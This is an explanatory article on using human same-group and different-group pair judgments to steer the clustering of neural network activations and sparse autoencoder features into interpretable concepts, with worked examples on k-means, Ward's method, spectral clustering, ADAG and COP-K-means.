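# Same-group and different-group judgments as human supervision for clustering neural activations into concepts

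## What is being grouped, and what a pair judgment says

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. Researchers have an enormous quantity of numbers to work with, so they often use clustering algorithms to sort the network's internal states or parts into groups. They hope each group will match a concept someone would recognise, such as German place names or the state of Texas, but some groups don't. One possible remedy is to ask people quick questions about whether two items belong together, and to use the answers to steer the clustering.

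Clustering algorithms that use pair judgments date back to 2000 (González-Almagro, Peralta and colleagues, *Semi-supervised Constrained Clustering*, 2023), and researchers have been clustering the internals of networks for years. But nobody appears to have published a study that uses human pair judgments to guide the clustering of a network's internals, so the evidence for and against the idea comes from work on these methods separately.

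### Activations and features

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) examines Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google whose activations are each 2,560 numbers long.

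*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model gets there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, but no single number in its activations stands for Texas. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept corresponding to a direction in the space of activations and the directions overlapping a little.

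To find the model's representation of Texas, researchers therefore train a second network that picks out such directions. Each direction is called a feature, a term for any single unit of a model's internals, including a neuron, that responds to some pattern in the input. In the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found features that they labelled "Texas" and "capital", and others that push the model towards particular outputs, which they labelled "say a capital" and "say Austin". They sorted these features by hand into groups, or supernodes. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

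Those features came from a tool called a cross-layer transcoder. Its better-known relative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), an encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes how strongly each feature $i$ responds to it:

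$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. A decoder rebuilds the activation from the feature directions $d_i$ and a constant $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over many activations:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The squared error penalises a poor reconstruction, the sum penalises heavy use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

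Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature in the largest dictionary responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. About 65% of that dictionary's features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, but the remaining 12 million or so are still too many for people to read one at a time. Researchers no longer need to train their own SAEs, because Google's Gemma Scope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) draws on, supplies ready-made dictionaries for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

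### What a point stands for

A clustering algorithm groups points, and the researcher chooses what each point represents. One choice is an activation. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) recorded the language model BERT's activations for about 210,000 word occurrences in news text and sorted them into 1,000 clusters at each layer. One cluster held decimal numbers that appear as percentages, and a neighbouring one held decimal numbers that appear as sums of money. To judge a pair of these points, a person reads two sentences with one word highlighted in each, such as the "9.6" in "9.6%" and in "9.6 billion euros", and decides whether the highlighted words belong together. With an image network, each point can be the activation for a patch of a picture, and the person compares two patches.

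The other choice is to make each point a feature, which makes pairs harder to judge. A feature responds across thousands of texts instead of being tied to one sentence, and people interpret it mainly by reading the excerpts on which it responds most strongly. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) describes this practice as poorly suited to exploration at scale. The judge has to compare two sets of excerpts and guess what each set has in common before deciding whether the two features belong in the same group.

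Excerpts also show only what activates a feature, not what the feature then does. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) described each neuron by both the input tokens that activate it and the outputs it promotes or suppresses. They often found neurons with similar inputs but opposite effects on the output. When they grouped these descriptions into 16 clusters with ordinary k-means, 14.4% of the pairs within clusters worked against each other on every output measured. A similarity measure designed to avoid this reduced the figure to 0.1%. The Dallas features pose a milder version of the problem. A judge comparing topics would group "capital" with "say a capital", while a judge comparing functions would separate them, as Lindsey and colleagues did. A question about features therefore has to specify whether judges should compare topic or function.

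The two choices partly overlap. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens in context, using a measurement other than activations, and compared the 510 resulting clusters with the features of an SAE. For 259 of the clusters, a single feature was active on at least 80% of the sampled members. The other 251 had no such feature, so judgments about tokens would not simply carry over to features.

### k-means, and why distance does not settle the answer

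Clustering in its plain form means dividing $n$ items into $K$ groups that do not overlap, so that the items in a group resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. The best-known method, k-means, measures resemblance by distance to a group's centre. It looks for the groups $C_1, \dots, C_K$ that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in C_k} \|x_i - \mu_k\|^2$$

where $\mu_k$ is the mean of the points in group $k$. After a random start, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, and then it moves every centre to the mean of the points now assigned to it. Neither step can raise the total, so the procedure always comes to rest, though sometimes on a grouping that small changes cannot improve and a different start would have beaten. Bair (2013), in *Semi-supervised clustering methods*, advises running it several times and keeping the lowest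 total.

Suppose the activations for the words Paris, Parisian, Rome and Roman sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, with the city varying along one side and noun versus adjective along the other. When k-means splits them into two groups, it minimizes the sum of squared distances from each point to its group's mean. That sum is 1 whether the words are grouped by city or by part of speech, so the two groupings tie. If the grammatical side is stretched to length 2, the sum is still 1 for grouping by part of speech but 4 for grouping by city, so k-means separates the nouns from the adjectives. A researcher who wanted cities gets the wrong groups even though k-means has minimized the sum correctly.

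People call clustering ill-posed because the data allow several good answers and the problem as stated does not determine which one to choose. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) gives the examples of crabs, which can be grouped equally well by species or by sex, and paintings, which can be grouped by style or by motif. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that which clusters count as true depends on the purpose. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, hold that nobody can judge a clustering method without knowing what the user wants the groups for.

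Even when the measure of distance is agreed, reasonable requirements for grouping can conflict. Ben-David (2018), in *Clustering*, gives the example of closely spaced points along a long line. If near neighbours must share a group, the whole line becomes one group, even though its two ends are far apart. Jon Kleinberg proved in 2002 that no method that divides items into flat groups can satisfy three modest-sounding requirements together: multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the groups unchanged, every possible grouping arises from some set of distances, and tightening the groups while moving them apart leaves them unchanged. The third requirement has been criticised. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) shows that methods that produce a tree of nested groups can satisfy all three. A tree helps when it is unclear how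 fine the groups should be, but it doesn't help much with Paris and Parisian, because groups based on city and groups based on part of speech don't nest inside each other.

Activations from real networks show the same mixture of criteria. Of the 1,000 clusters that Dalvi and colleagues found in BERT's last layer, 297 matched a part of speech, 229 a pattern of capital letters and 96 a tag for meaning. Merging the parts of speech into nine coarse classes raised the part-of-speech matches to half of the clusters. Three annotators looked at 279 of the clusters and found 243 meaningful, often in more than one way. For example, the words in one cluster all ended in "-est" and were also superlatives. So the typical failure is probably a cluster with a meaning other than the one the researcher wanted.

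### Must-links and cannot-links

Pair judgments can supply the missing criterion. A must-link is a judgment that two items belong in the same group, and a cannot-link is a judgment that they belong in different groups. In Bair's example, a researcher looks up three documents and finds two romance novels for teenagers and an article from a medical journal. The researcher records a must-link between the novels and a cannot-link between each novel and the article. An algorithm can treat such judgments as rules it may never break or as preferences it may override with a penalty. *Constrained K-means Clustering with Background Knowledge* (Wagstaff, Cardie and colleagues, 2001) takes the first approach with its COP-K-means method. *Active Semi-Supervision for Pairwise Constrained Clustering* (Basu, Banerjee and Mooney, 2004) takes the second with PCK-means.

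Some judgments follow from others. If A belongs with B and B belongs with C, then A belongs with C. If A belongs with B but B does not belong with C, then A does not belong with C. If B belongs with neither A nor C, A and C may or may not share a group. The wording of the question matters because sharing a group is transitive, whereas similarity, as Ben-David points out, may not be. A judge who hears the question as "are these similar?" could say yes to each neighbouring pair along Ben-David's line, which would put the whole line in one group.

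Researchers describe pair judgments as weak supervision, because they convey less than labels do. This is partly an advantage, since the judge need not name anything or know how many groups there will be. Someone who labels items needs a list of concepts, or at least one concept to start from. In *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), for instance, the user picks a visual concept such as "shadow" and marks image patches that do or do not contain it. Nobody has a full list of the concepts inside a network. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018), five people sorted maps of the image regions that drove a bird classifier's decisions. The researchers deliberately gave them no fixed set of categories, because the concepts were unknown in advance and could differ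 from person to person. These annotators built whole groups by hand, with no algorithm to extend the groups to other items.

The disadvantage is that each answer determines little about the grouping. A full set of labels implies every pair judgment, and *Neural network-based clustering using pairwise constraints* (2015) produced its pairs by checking whether two images had the same class label. But pair judgments do not imply the labels. Cannot-links between all of three items show that there are at least three groups, but not whether there is a fourth or what any of them is about. There are also too many pairs to judge. Among $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is about 22 billion for the 210,000 word occurrences in the BERT study. Any set of judgments that people could realistically make leaves nearly all of these pairs undecided, and the algorithm has to decide the rest from the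 distances between items.

In the four-word example, one must-link between Paris and Parisian breaks the tie in favour of cities on the original square, but it isn't enough on the stretched version. There, the best grouping that satisfies the must-link puts Paris, Parisian and Rome together and leaves Roman alone. Its within-group sum of squares is 3.33, compared with 4 for grouping by city. The researcher gets the intended grouping by city only after adding a second must-link, between Rome and Roman.

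Dalvi and colleagues came close to collecting judgments of this kind on a network's internals. They asked annotators whether neighbouring clusters would combine into a meaningful group, as American rock bands and British rock bands combine into rock bands. Annotators said yes for 142 of 187 clusters. Their answers became part of the labels but did not change the clustering. The answers would also have been awkward to use as must-links, because a person can agree that two clusters would make a sensible larger group and still prefer to keep them separate. A usable pair question has to specify how fine the groups should be and whether they follow topic, grammar or function.

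### Scoring a grouping

To find out whether judgments have improved a clustering, researchers compare the result with a reference grouping they trust. The Rand index measures agreement between the two groupings as the share of all pairs of items that both put together or both keep apart.

If the reference groups the words by city and the result is the lopsided grouping from above, with Roman alone, the two groupings agree on three of the six pairs. Both put Paris with Parisian, and both separate Roman from those two words. They disagree on the three pairs that include Rome. The Rand index is therefore 3/6, or 0.5.

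Agreement on half the pairs is weaker than it sounds, because with many small groups almost every pair is a "different" pair, and even a careless grouping agrees with the reference on most pairs. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by rescaling the score so that random groupings with the same group sizes average 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Normalised mutual information measures how much knowing an item's group in one grouping reduces uncertainty about its group in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Matched accuracy pairs each cluster with at most one reference group, so that as many items as possible belong to the group paired with their cluster, and gives the share of items that do.

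| Result, scored against the two cities | Rand | Adjusted Rand | Normalised mutual information | Matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Parisian, Rome / Roman | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Paris, Rome / Parisian, Roman | 0.33 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The same lopsided result scores anywhere from 0 to 0.75 depending on the index, so a score means little without knowing which index produced it. The nouns-and-adjectives grouping is grammatically valid, but it scores below the muddled one on all four indices because the reference grouped the words by city.

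## How activations are grouped without human judgments

Pair judgments are worth collecting only if they improve on what a clustering algorithm finds without them. Researchers have applied several such algorithms to the internals of neural networks, choosing the settings but giving the algorithms no judgments about individual items. When people took part in these studies, it was mostly to check the results at the end.

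### Clustering image patches

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), a widely used method for image classifiers, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). ACE takes a trained classifier and pictures of one class, such as police vans, and returns groups of image patches that are meant to represent the concepts behind the classifier's decisions.

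ACE first cuts each picture into patches of similar-looking pixels at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 patches per picture. The fine patches tend to capture textures and the coarse ones whole objects. Ghorbani and colleagues used 50 pictures per class, which gives about 7,000 patches per class. ACE resizes each patch to the classifier's normal input size, runs it through the network and records the activation at one chosen layer. It then clusters the activations with k-means and discards patches far from the centre of their cluster, on the assumption that they are either meaningless or belong to a concept too rare to form a cluster, such as grass that appears in only one police-van picture.

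The last step scores the importance of each remaining cluster with TCAV. The score is the share of the class's pictures for which the classifier becomes more confident in the class when the researcher nudges the picture's activation towards those of the cluster. On Inception-V3, a standard classifier, the most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked.

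About 30 people judged the clusters. Shown six image patches, five of them from one cluster, they picked the odd one out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. When they described a cluster in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym of it. The patches in a cluster therefore seem to belong together, but these tests don't show whether other patches of the same concept ended up outside it.

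ACE handles each class separately, so some of its clusters certainly capture the same concept. For example, it can find white fur once among white wolves and again among Samoyeds. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, added a second round of clustering to group similar concepts from different classes. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, clustered the activations of whole pictures. They wrote that a perfect cluster would contain every input that shows a concept and no others, and that no second cluster would capture the same concept. They don't expect any algorithm to achieve this on real data.

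### Ward's method

For language models, the usual choice has been a method that builds a tree. Ward's agglomerative clustering starts with every point in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges two clusters. At each step it picks the pair $A$, $B$ whose merger adds least to the within-cluster sum of squares, the same total that k-means minimises. The cost of a merger is

$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2$$

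where $|A|$ is the number of points in $A$ and $\mu_A$ is their mean. The researcher then cuts the tree at the level that gives the desired number of clusters.

In the stretched version of the four-word example, merging Paris with Rome increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 0.5, while merging Paris with Parisian increases it by 2. Ward's method therefore joins the two nouns, then the two adjectives, and finally all four words, so no cut through the resulting tree groups the words by city.

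Dalvi and colleagues used Ward's method for their BERT clusters. A cluster of percentages and a cluster of sums of money merged one level up the tree. They set the number of clusters by trial, to avoid clusters of more than 1,000 tokens without creating many with fewer than five distinct words. They also tried two standard automatic criteria for choosing the number, but neither gave reliable results.

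The method also needs a lot of memory because it uses the distance between every two points, which takes about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 activations. Dalvi and colleagues began with about 5 million tokens and got down to 210,000 by dropping grammatical words such as "the", words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. As a result, a concept that BERT represents mainly through common words could not form a cluster in their study. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) later adopted the same clustering procedure to explain classifiers' predictions.

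### Spectral clustering and ADAG

Both k-means and Ward's method need coordinates. Spectral clustering needs only a table $A$ that gives the similarity of every two items, so a researcher can define similarity in any way that yields a number. The algorithm treats the table as a network of items joined by links of varying strength, and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. To do so it computes

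$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A\, D^{-1/2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding each item's total similarity to all items. It takes the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues, uses their entries as new coordinates for the items, and runs k-means on those.

If the table gives a similarity of 1 to Paris and Parisian and to Rome and Roman, and 0 to every other pair of different words, the network splits into two separate pieces. In the new coordinates, the two words for each city have the same position, so k-means groups the words by city, however far apart their original activations were.

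ADAG, the system that Arora and colleagues built to group neurons, depends on this freedom. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For each question they kept only the neurons that contributed noticeably to the five likeliest next tokens. They then gave each neuron $m$ two profiles. The input-attribution profile has one number for each token $x_i$ of the question, and the output-contribution profile has one for each candidate answer token with score $y_j$:

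$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Contrib}_j = m\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

Each number is a quantity multiplied by its gradient. The first estimates how much of the neuron's activity comes from token $i$, and the second estimates how much the neuron adds to or subtracts from the score of answer $j$.

To compare two neurons on one question, ADAG computes the cosine similarity $a$ of their input profiles and the cosine similarity $c$ of their output profiles, and sets negative values to zero. It then takes the harmonic mean, $2ac/(a+c)$, and averages the result over all the questions in which both neurons appear. The harmonic mean is low unless both similarities are high. For example, an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 give a score of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons with opposite effects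 on the output score 0. Spectral clustering then sorts the neurons into $k$ clusters, with $k$ chosen by hand. Arora and colleagues used 64 clusters for the capitals questions, 20 for a set of prompts about medical advice and 256 for two-digit addition.

They compared ADAG with standard algorithms that received the two profiles joined into one vector. One of their measures was the silhouette, which for each neuron is $(q-p)/\max(p,q)$, where $p$ is the neuron's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $q$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the neuron is closer on average to another cluster than to its own. The size variation in the table is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean.

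| Method | Silhouette, 16 / 64 clusters | Pairs within clusters with opposite output effects, 16 / 64 | Size variation, 16 / 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG (harmonic mean) | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.34 / 0.39 |
| k-means | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% | 2.97 / 4.16 |
| Ward | −0.08 / −0.05 | 14.6% / 12.4% | 3.28 / 5.18 |
| Spectral, similarity from ordinary distance | −0.17 / −0.18 | 20.2% / 22.5% | 3.81 / 7.12 |

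ADAG does better on every measure, although a silhouette of 0.19 still means that the clusters are barely separated. The silhouette also somewhat favours ADAG, because Arora and colleagues computed it from the cosine similarity of the profiles, which ADAG uses too. The difference in cluster sizes is more striking, because the last method in the table hardly divided the neurons. With 64 clusters, its size variation of 7.12 is possible only if one cluster holds roughly 80% of the neurons or more.

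That method is also spectral clustering, which suggests that ADAG's advantage comes more from its similarity measure than from the algorithm. Consistent with this, when Arora and colleagues replaced only ADAG's harmonic mean with an ordinary average, the silhouette at 16 clusters fell from 0.07 to −0.10 and the share of pairs with opposite effects rose from 0.1% to 1.3%. Another variant reached a silhouette of 0.27 at 64 clusters, higher than ADAG's, but 5.2% of its pairs had opposite effects and its clusters were much less even in size. Arora and colleagues preferred the harmonic mean because they wanted balanced clusters that a researcher could switch on and off as a unit.

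The clusters affect the model's output as units. Switching off the one labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. In the medical-advice prompts, switching off a cluster that responds to the word "pills" raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%. But none of the three measures in the table compares the clusters with groups that a person made. Arora and colleagues had eight hand-made groups for the Dallas question, including "Texas" and "say a capital", but used them only to test how well a language model describes a group.

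### The similarity measure decides what counts as the same

ADAG treats two neurons as the same if they respond to similar tokens and shift the answer in the same direction. Someone has to choose this criterion before the clustering starts, and other researchers have chosen different ones. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) used spectral clustering to group text samples by the gradients they produced in a language model, so two samples counted as the same if predicting them relied on the same parts of the model. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) states its criterion in words, instructing a language model to keep features for "say X" separate from features for "X".

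Technical settings can change what counts as the same. In ACE, activations from early layers group patches by colour and texture, and those from later layers group them by object. Ghorbani and colleagues chose a late layer as a compromise. Bäuerle and colleagues had to decide whether position should count, since the raw activations for an animal at the top of a picture differ from those for the same animal at the bottom. They removed position by summarising each unit's responses across the picture. Taking the maximum makes pictures similar if they contain the same thing anywhere, while taking the mean also accounts for how much of it there is.

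Two obvious measures of how similar SAE features are to each other are the cosine similarity of their directions and how often they fire together. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ran spectral clustering with each measure on about 16,000 features from the small open model Gemma 2 2B. They counted two features as firing together if both were active within the same stretch of 256 tokens. When they split the features into two groups, one contained features for code and mathematics and the other contained features for ordinary English. The groupings from the two measures agreed 954 standard deviations more than chance would predict. However, with so many features, even modest agreement would be highly significant, and the groups were very broad.

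The similarity measures give different results on narrower concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took three features each for colours, days of the week and temperature from SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B, and tested which of five similarity measures recovered the three groups. Comparing the features' directions did not recover them, and neither did correlating the strengths of their responses. The probability that one feature fires given that the other does separated the groups cleanly. So did the Ising coupling, a measure from physics that estimates how strongly two features directly promote or inhibit each other's firing, after accounting for how often each fires and for all the other features.

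The Ising coupling works because strong inhibition can also indicate that two features are related. For example, a feature for Monday and a feature for Tuesday may almost never fire together because each responds to a different day of the week. A small test on nine features shows that features a person would obviously group can point in unrelated directions. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon and Magarinos-Docampo, 2026) compared the networks of words that appear around each feature's strongest responses, and recovered groups for punctuation, scripts and code templates that clustering by direction had missed.

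A researcher who knows exactly when two activations belong in the same group can often build a similarity measure to group them. Pair judgments are more useful to a researcher who can recognise the right groups by looking at them but can't write a formula for them.

### How well features match human concepts

All of this assumes that the features are suitable for grouping into concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues tested this assumption in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026). They trained four kinds of SAE, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features, on the outputs of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and compared the features with labels that people had already given to the images. One set of bird photographs was labeled with 312 attributes, such as "striped breast", and a set of everyday scenes was labeled with 80 kinds of object.

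For each attribute, they recorded which images had it and which images made a given feature fire. They scored the match with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of firing images that have the attribute) and recall (the share of images with the attribute that make the feature fire). Since a concept may be spread over several features, they also built small coalitions of features. They did this by picking the feature that best matched the attribute, setting aside the images it covered, and repeating with the remaining images until another feature no longer helped. A coalition counts as active if any of its features fires. A large dictionary will contain some good matches by luck, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

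Coalitions matched the attributes better than single features did for all four kinds of SAE. Taking the features with the best individual scores worked badly because they tend to duplicate one another. For one kind of SAE trained on the everyday scenes, with up to ten features per coalition, the step-by-step procedure scored 0.34 with a dictionary of 256 features and 0.40 with 2,048. Taking the ten best individual features scored 0.08 and 0.16, respectively. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per bird attribute, half the attributes needed five or fewer.

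On the bird photographs, every SAE scored well below a linear probe, a simple classifier trained with the labels on the same network outputs. The outputs therefore contain attribute information that the features do not isolate. The coalitions' scores probably overstate how well an algorithm could group the features without labels, because the procedure used the human labels to choose the coalitions. The study covers only images, so it is unclear how far the scores carry over to language models.

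A feature can also match a label by accident. Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one or removing an umbrella from a street, and kept about 2,900 pairs of bird pictures and 2,500 pairs of scenes. They then checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. For one kind of SAE on the CLIP bird data, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to the edits peaked with far fewer features and then fell sharply. They also found that a popular label-free score, which measures whether each feature responds to similar images, barely distinguished trained SAEs from random ones. This is a reason to be cautious about any measure that uses no human judgments, including the silhouette.

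### Which errors a pair judgment could correct

Unsupervised clusters often merge two concepts. One of Dalvi and colleagues' BERT clusters put "Granny" and "Aunt" together with "Maid" and "housekeeper", and one of ADAG's 64 clusters promotes answers about both Georgia and Louisiana. Cannot-links directly address this error. Unsupervised clusters can also split one concept across several clusters. ADAG produced separate clusters labeled "not[geography answers]", "not[capital answers]", "not[factual answers]" and "not[direct answers]", all of which suppress the correct answer. A language model wrote these labels, and they may hide real differences between the clusters. If the clusters do play the same role, must-links could join them.

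Both errors occur in the same clustering, so changing $k$ can't fix both. Fewer clusters would merge more states, and more clusters would probably split the suppressing neurons further. People can use pair judgments to request a finer division in one place and a coarser one in another.

Human judgments could also correct groups based on surface form. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, searched the features of Gemma 2 2B for "fox" and repeatedly got features about Fox News, with "wolf" as their nearest neighbour. Few people would group the broadcaster with the animal. In the same model, Li and colleagues found that the main direction of variation in the earliest activations was word length. This hid the relation between countries and their capitals until they removed it, which required examples already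 in the right groups. Whether a surface grouping is an error depends on the purpose. ADAG has a cluster for New Hampshire, New Mexico and New Jersey, which makes little sense as geography but is reasonable for a model that has to predict "New" as the next token.

Judgments about pairs can't fix some other failures. Clustering assigns whole items to groups, so it can't split an item that mixes two concepts. Klotz and colleagues found a feature that matched "sports ball" but responded to tennis scenes in general, including one with no ball in sight. Regrouping features won't separate the ball from the tennis, but clustering image patches instead might, if the underlying activations distinguish the two. Judgments also can't restore data that an earlier step removed, such as the common words in the BERT study or the rare patches that ACE discards.

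The hardest case is a concept that the representation lacks. Klotz and colleagues looked for features matching purple underparts, which very few of the birds have. None of the four images that most strongly activated the best-matching feature showed purple underparts, which they attributed to the SAE having seen too few examples. If the activations don't distinguish purple underparts from dark ones, a cannot-link between a purple patch and a dark patch will at most separate those two, and it gives the algorithm no way to place a third.

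## Judgments as rules that may not be broken: COP-K-means

The simplest way to make a clustering algorithm respect pair judgments is to forbid it to contradict them. COP-K-means, which Wagstaff and colleagues introduced in 2001, adds this rule to k-means. It takes the items, the number of clusters and the two lists of judgments, and it returns either a grouping that satisfies every judgment or no grouping at all. Researchers call judgments used in this way hard constraints.

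The tests of COP-K-means used ordinary data, such as records of diseased soybean plants, and judgments generated by a program. They therefore give evidence about the clustering step, but not about network internals or human judges.

### What the judgments imply

Before clustering, COP-K-means computes the transitive closure of the constraints, adding every must-link and cannot-link that follows from the ones given. Suppose a judge grouping features by US state says that Dallas belongs with Houston and with Austin, that Atlanta belongs with Savannah, and that Dallas does not belong with Savannah. The must-links form a Texas group of three features and a Georgia group of two. The cannot-link between Dallas and Savannah then separates every Texas feature from every Georgia feature, so the four answers settle all ten pairs.

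Finding the must-linked groups is quick even for large data sets. Davidson and Ravi show in *Clustering With Constraints* that the time grows only in proportion to the number of items and judgments.

The closure also exposes some mistakes. If the judge adds that Austin belongs with Atlanta, the answers contradict each other, because Dallas and Savannah would have to be both together and apart. Wagstaff (2002), in *Intelligent Clustering with Instance-Level Constraints*, suggests alerting the user and asking for a new set of judgments. However, the contradiction does not show which answer was wrong.

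A mistake is more dangerous when no other judgment contradicts it. Suppose the judge never compared Dallas with Savannah, and wrongly says that Austin belongs with Atlanta. The closure then puts all five features in one group, which creates six false must-links, one for each pair of a Texas feature and a Georgia feature. With 20 features in each group, the same mistake would create 400. Any cannot-link between the Texas group and a Florida feature would also apply to the Georgia features.

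Small error rates add up for the same reason. Joining 21 features into one group takes at least 20 must-links. If each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only about 36% of the time. Wagstaff recommends hard constraints only for information known to be very reliable.

### Placing the items one at a time

With the closure in hand, COP-K-means runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting centre for each cluster.
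2. Go through the items in a fixed order. For each item, try the clusters from the nearest centre to the farthest, and put the item in the first one that breaks no judgment. If every cluster would break a judgment, stop and return nothing.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the items now in its cluster.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters stop changing.

The violation check in step 2 rules out a cluster for an item if one of the item's must-link partners is already in a different cluster, or if one of its cannot-link partners is already in this one. Wagstaff and colleagues include the word "already" in their explanation but not in their pseudocode, which, taken literally, would prevent the first member of a must-linked pair from joining any cluster.

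It also means the result can depend on the order of the items. Suppose five features lie at positions 0, 1, 4, 6 and 7 on a line. With two clusters, plain k-means gives {0, 1} and {4, 6, 7}, with centres at 0.5 and 5.67 and a total squared error of 5.17. Suppose we then add a must-link between 1 and 4 and start COP-K-means from those two centres.

If the algorithm assigns the features from left to right, it puts the features at 0 and 1 in the left cluster. The feature at 4 is nearer to the right centre, but its partner is already in the left cluster, so it has to go there. The features at 6 and 7 go in the right cluster. The centres move to 1.67 and 6.5, the next pass changes nothing, and the algorithm stops with an error of 9.17.

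If the algorithm assigns the feature at 4 first, nothing prevents it from joining the cluster on the right, which is nearer. The feature at 1 must then join the same cluster as its partner, although it is next to the feature at 0. The result is {0} and {1, 4, 6, 7}, with an error of 21.0. Another pass doesn't help, because the algorithm again assigns the feature at 4 first and the same assignments follow.

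Both results satisfy the must-link, but the first fits the data much better. In her 2002 thesis, Wagstaff removed this problem by replacing each must-linked group with a single point at the group's mean, weighted by the number of items in the group. In the example, the features at 1 and 4 become one point at 2.5 with weight 2. That point is nearer to 0.5 than to 5.67, so the algorithm finds the better grouping whatever order it assigns the points in.

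Merging doesn't work for cannot-links, because the two items have to stay separate. If the judge gives a single cannot-link between 6 and 7 instead, the algorithm puts whichever it places first in the nearby right-hand cluster and has to put the other in the left-hand cluster. The best grouping that obeys this cannot-link is {0, 1, 4, 6} and {7}, with an error of 22.75, but neither order in the table finds it.

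| Judgment | Order | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | {0, 1}, {4, 6, 7} | 5.17 |
| Must-link 1–4 | Left to right | {0, 1, 4}, {6, 7} | 9.17 |
| Must-link 1–4 | 4 first | {0}, {1, 4, 6, 7} | 21.0 |
| Cannot-link 6–7 | Left to right | {0, 1, 7}, {4, 6} | 30.67 |
| Cannot-link 6–7 | 7 first | {0, 1, 6}, {4, 7} | 25.17 |

### When no legal cluster is left

Sometimes no grouping can satisfy the judgments. If a judge says that three features all differ from one another, they can't fit into two clusters. Wagstaff (2001) warned users of the algorithm's browser demo, *Constrained K-means Demonstration*, that nothing would happen when they clicked the button in such a case.

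With more items, it becomes hard to tell whether a legal grouping exists. If each must-linked group and each remaining item is a dot, and a line joins any two dots that have a cannot-link, then putting the dots into $k$ clusters without breaking a cannot-link is the same as colouring them with $k$ colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. This is the graph colouring problem, which is NP-complete for three or more colours. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Davidson and Ravi used this connection to prove that deciding whether a legal grouping exists is also NP-complete when there are cannot-links and three or more clusters. It is easy with two clusters, or with must-links alone.

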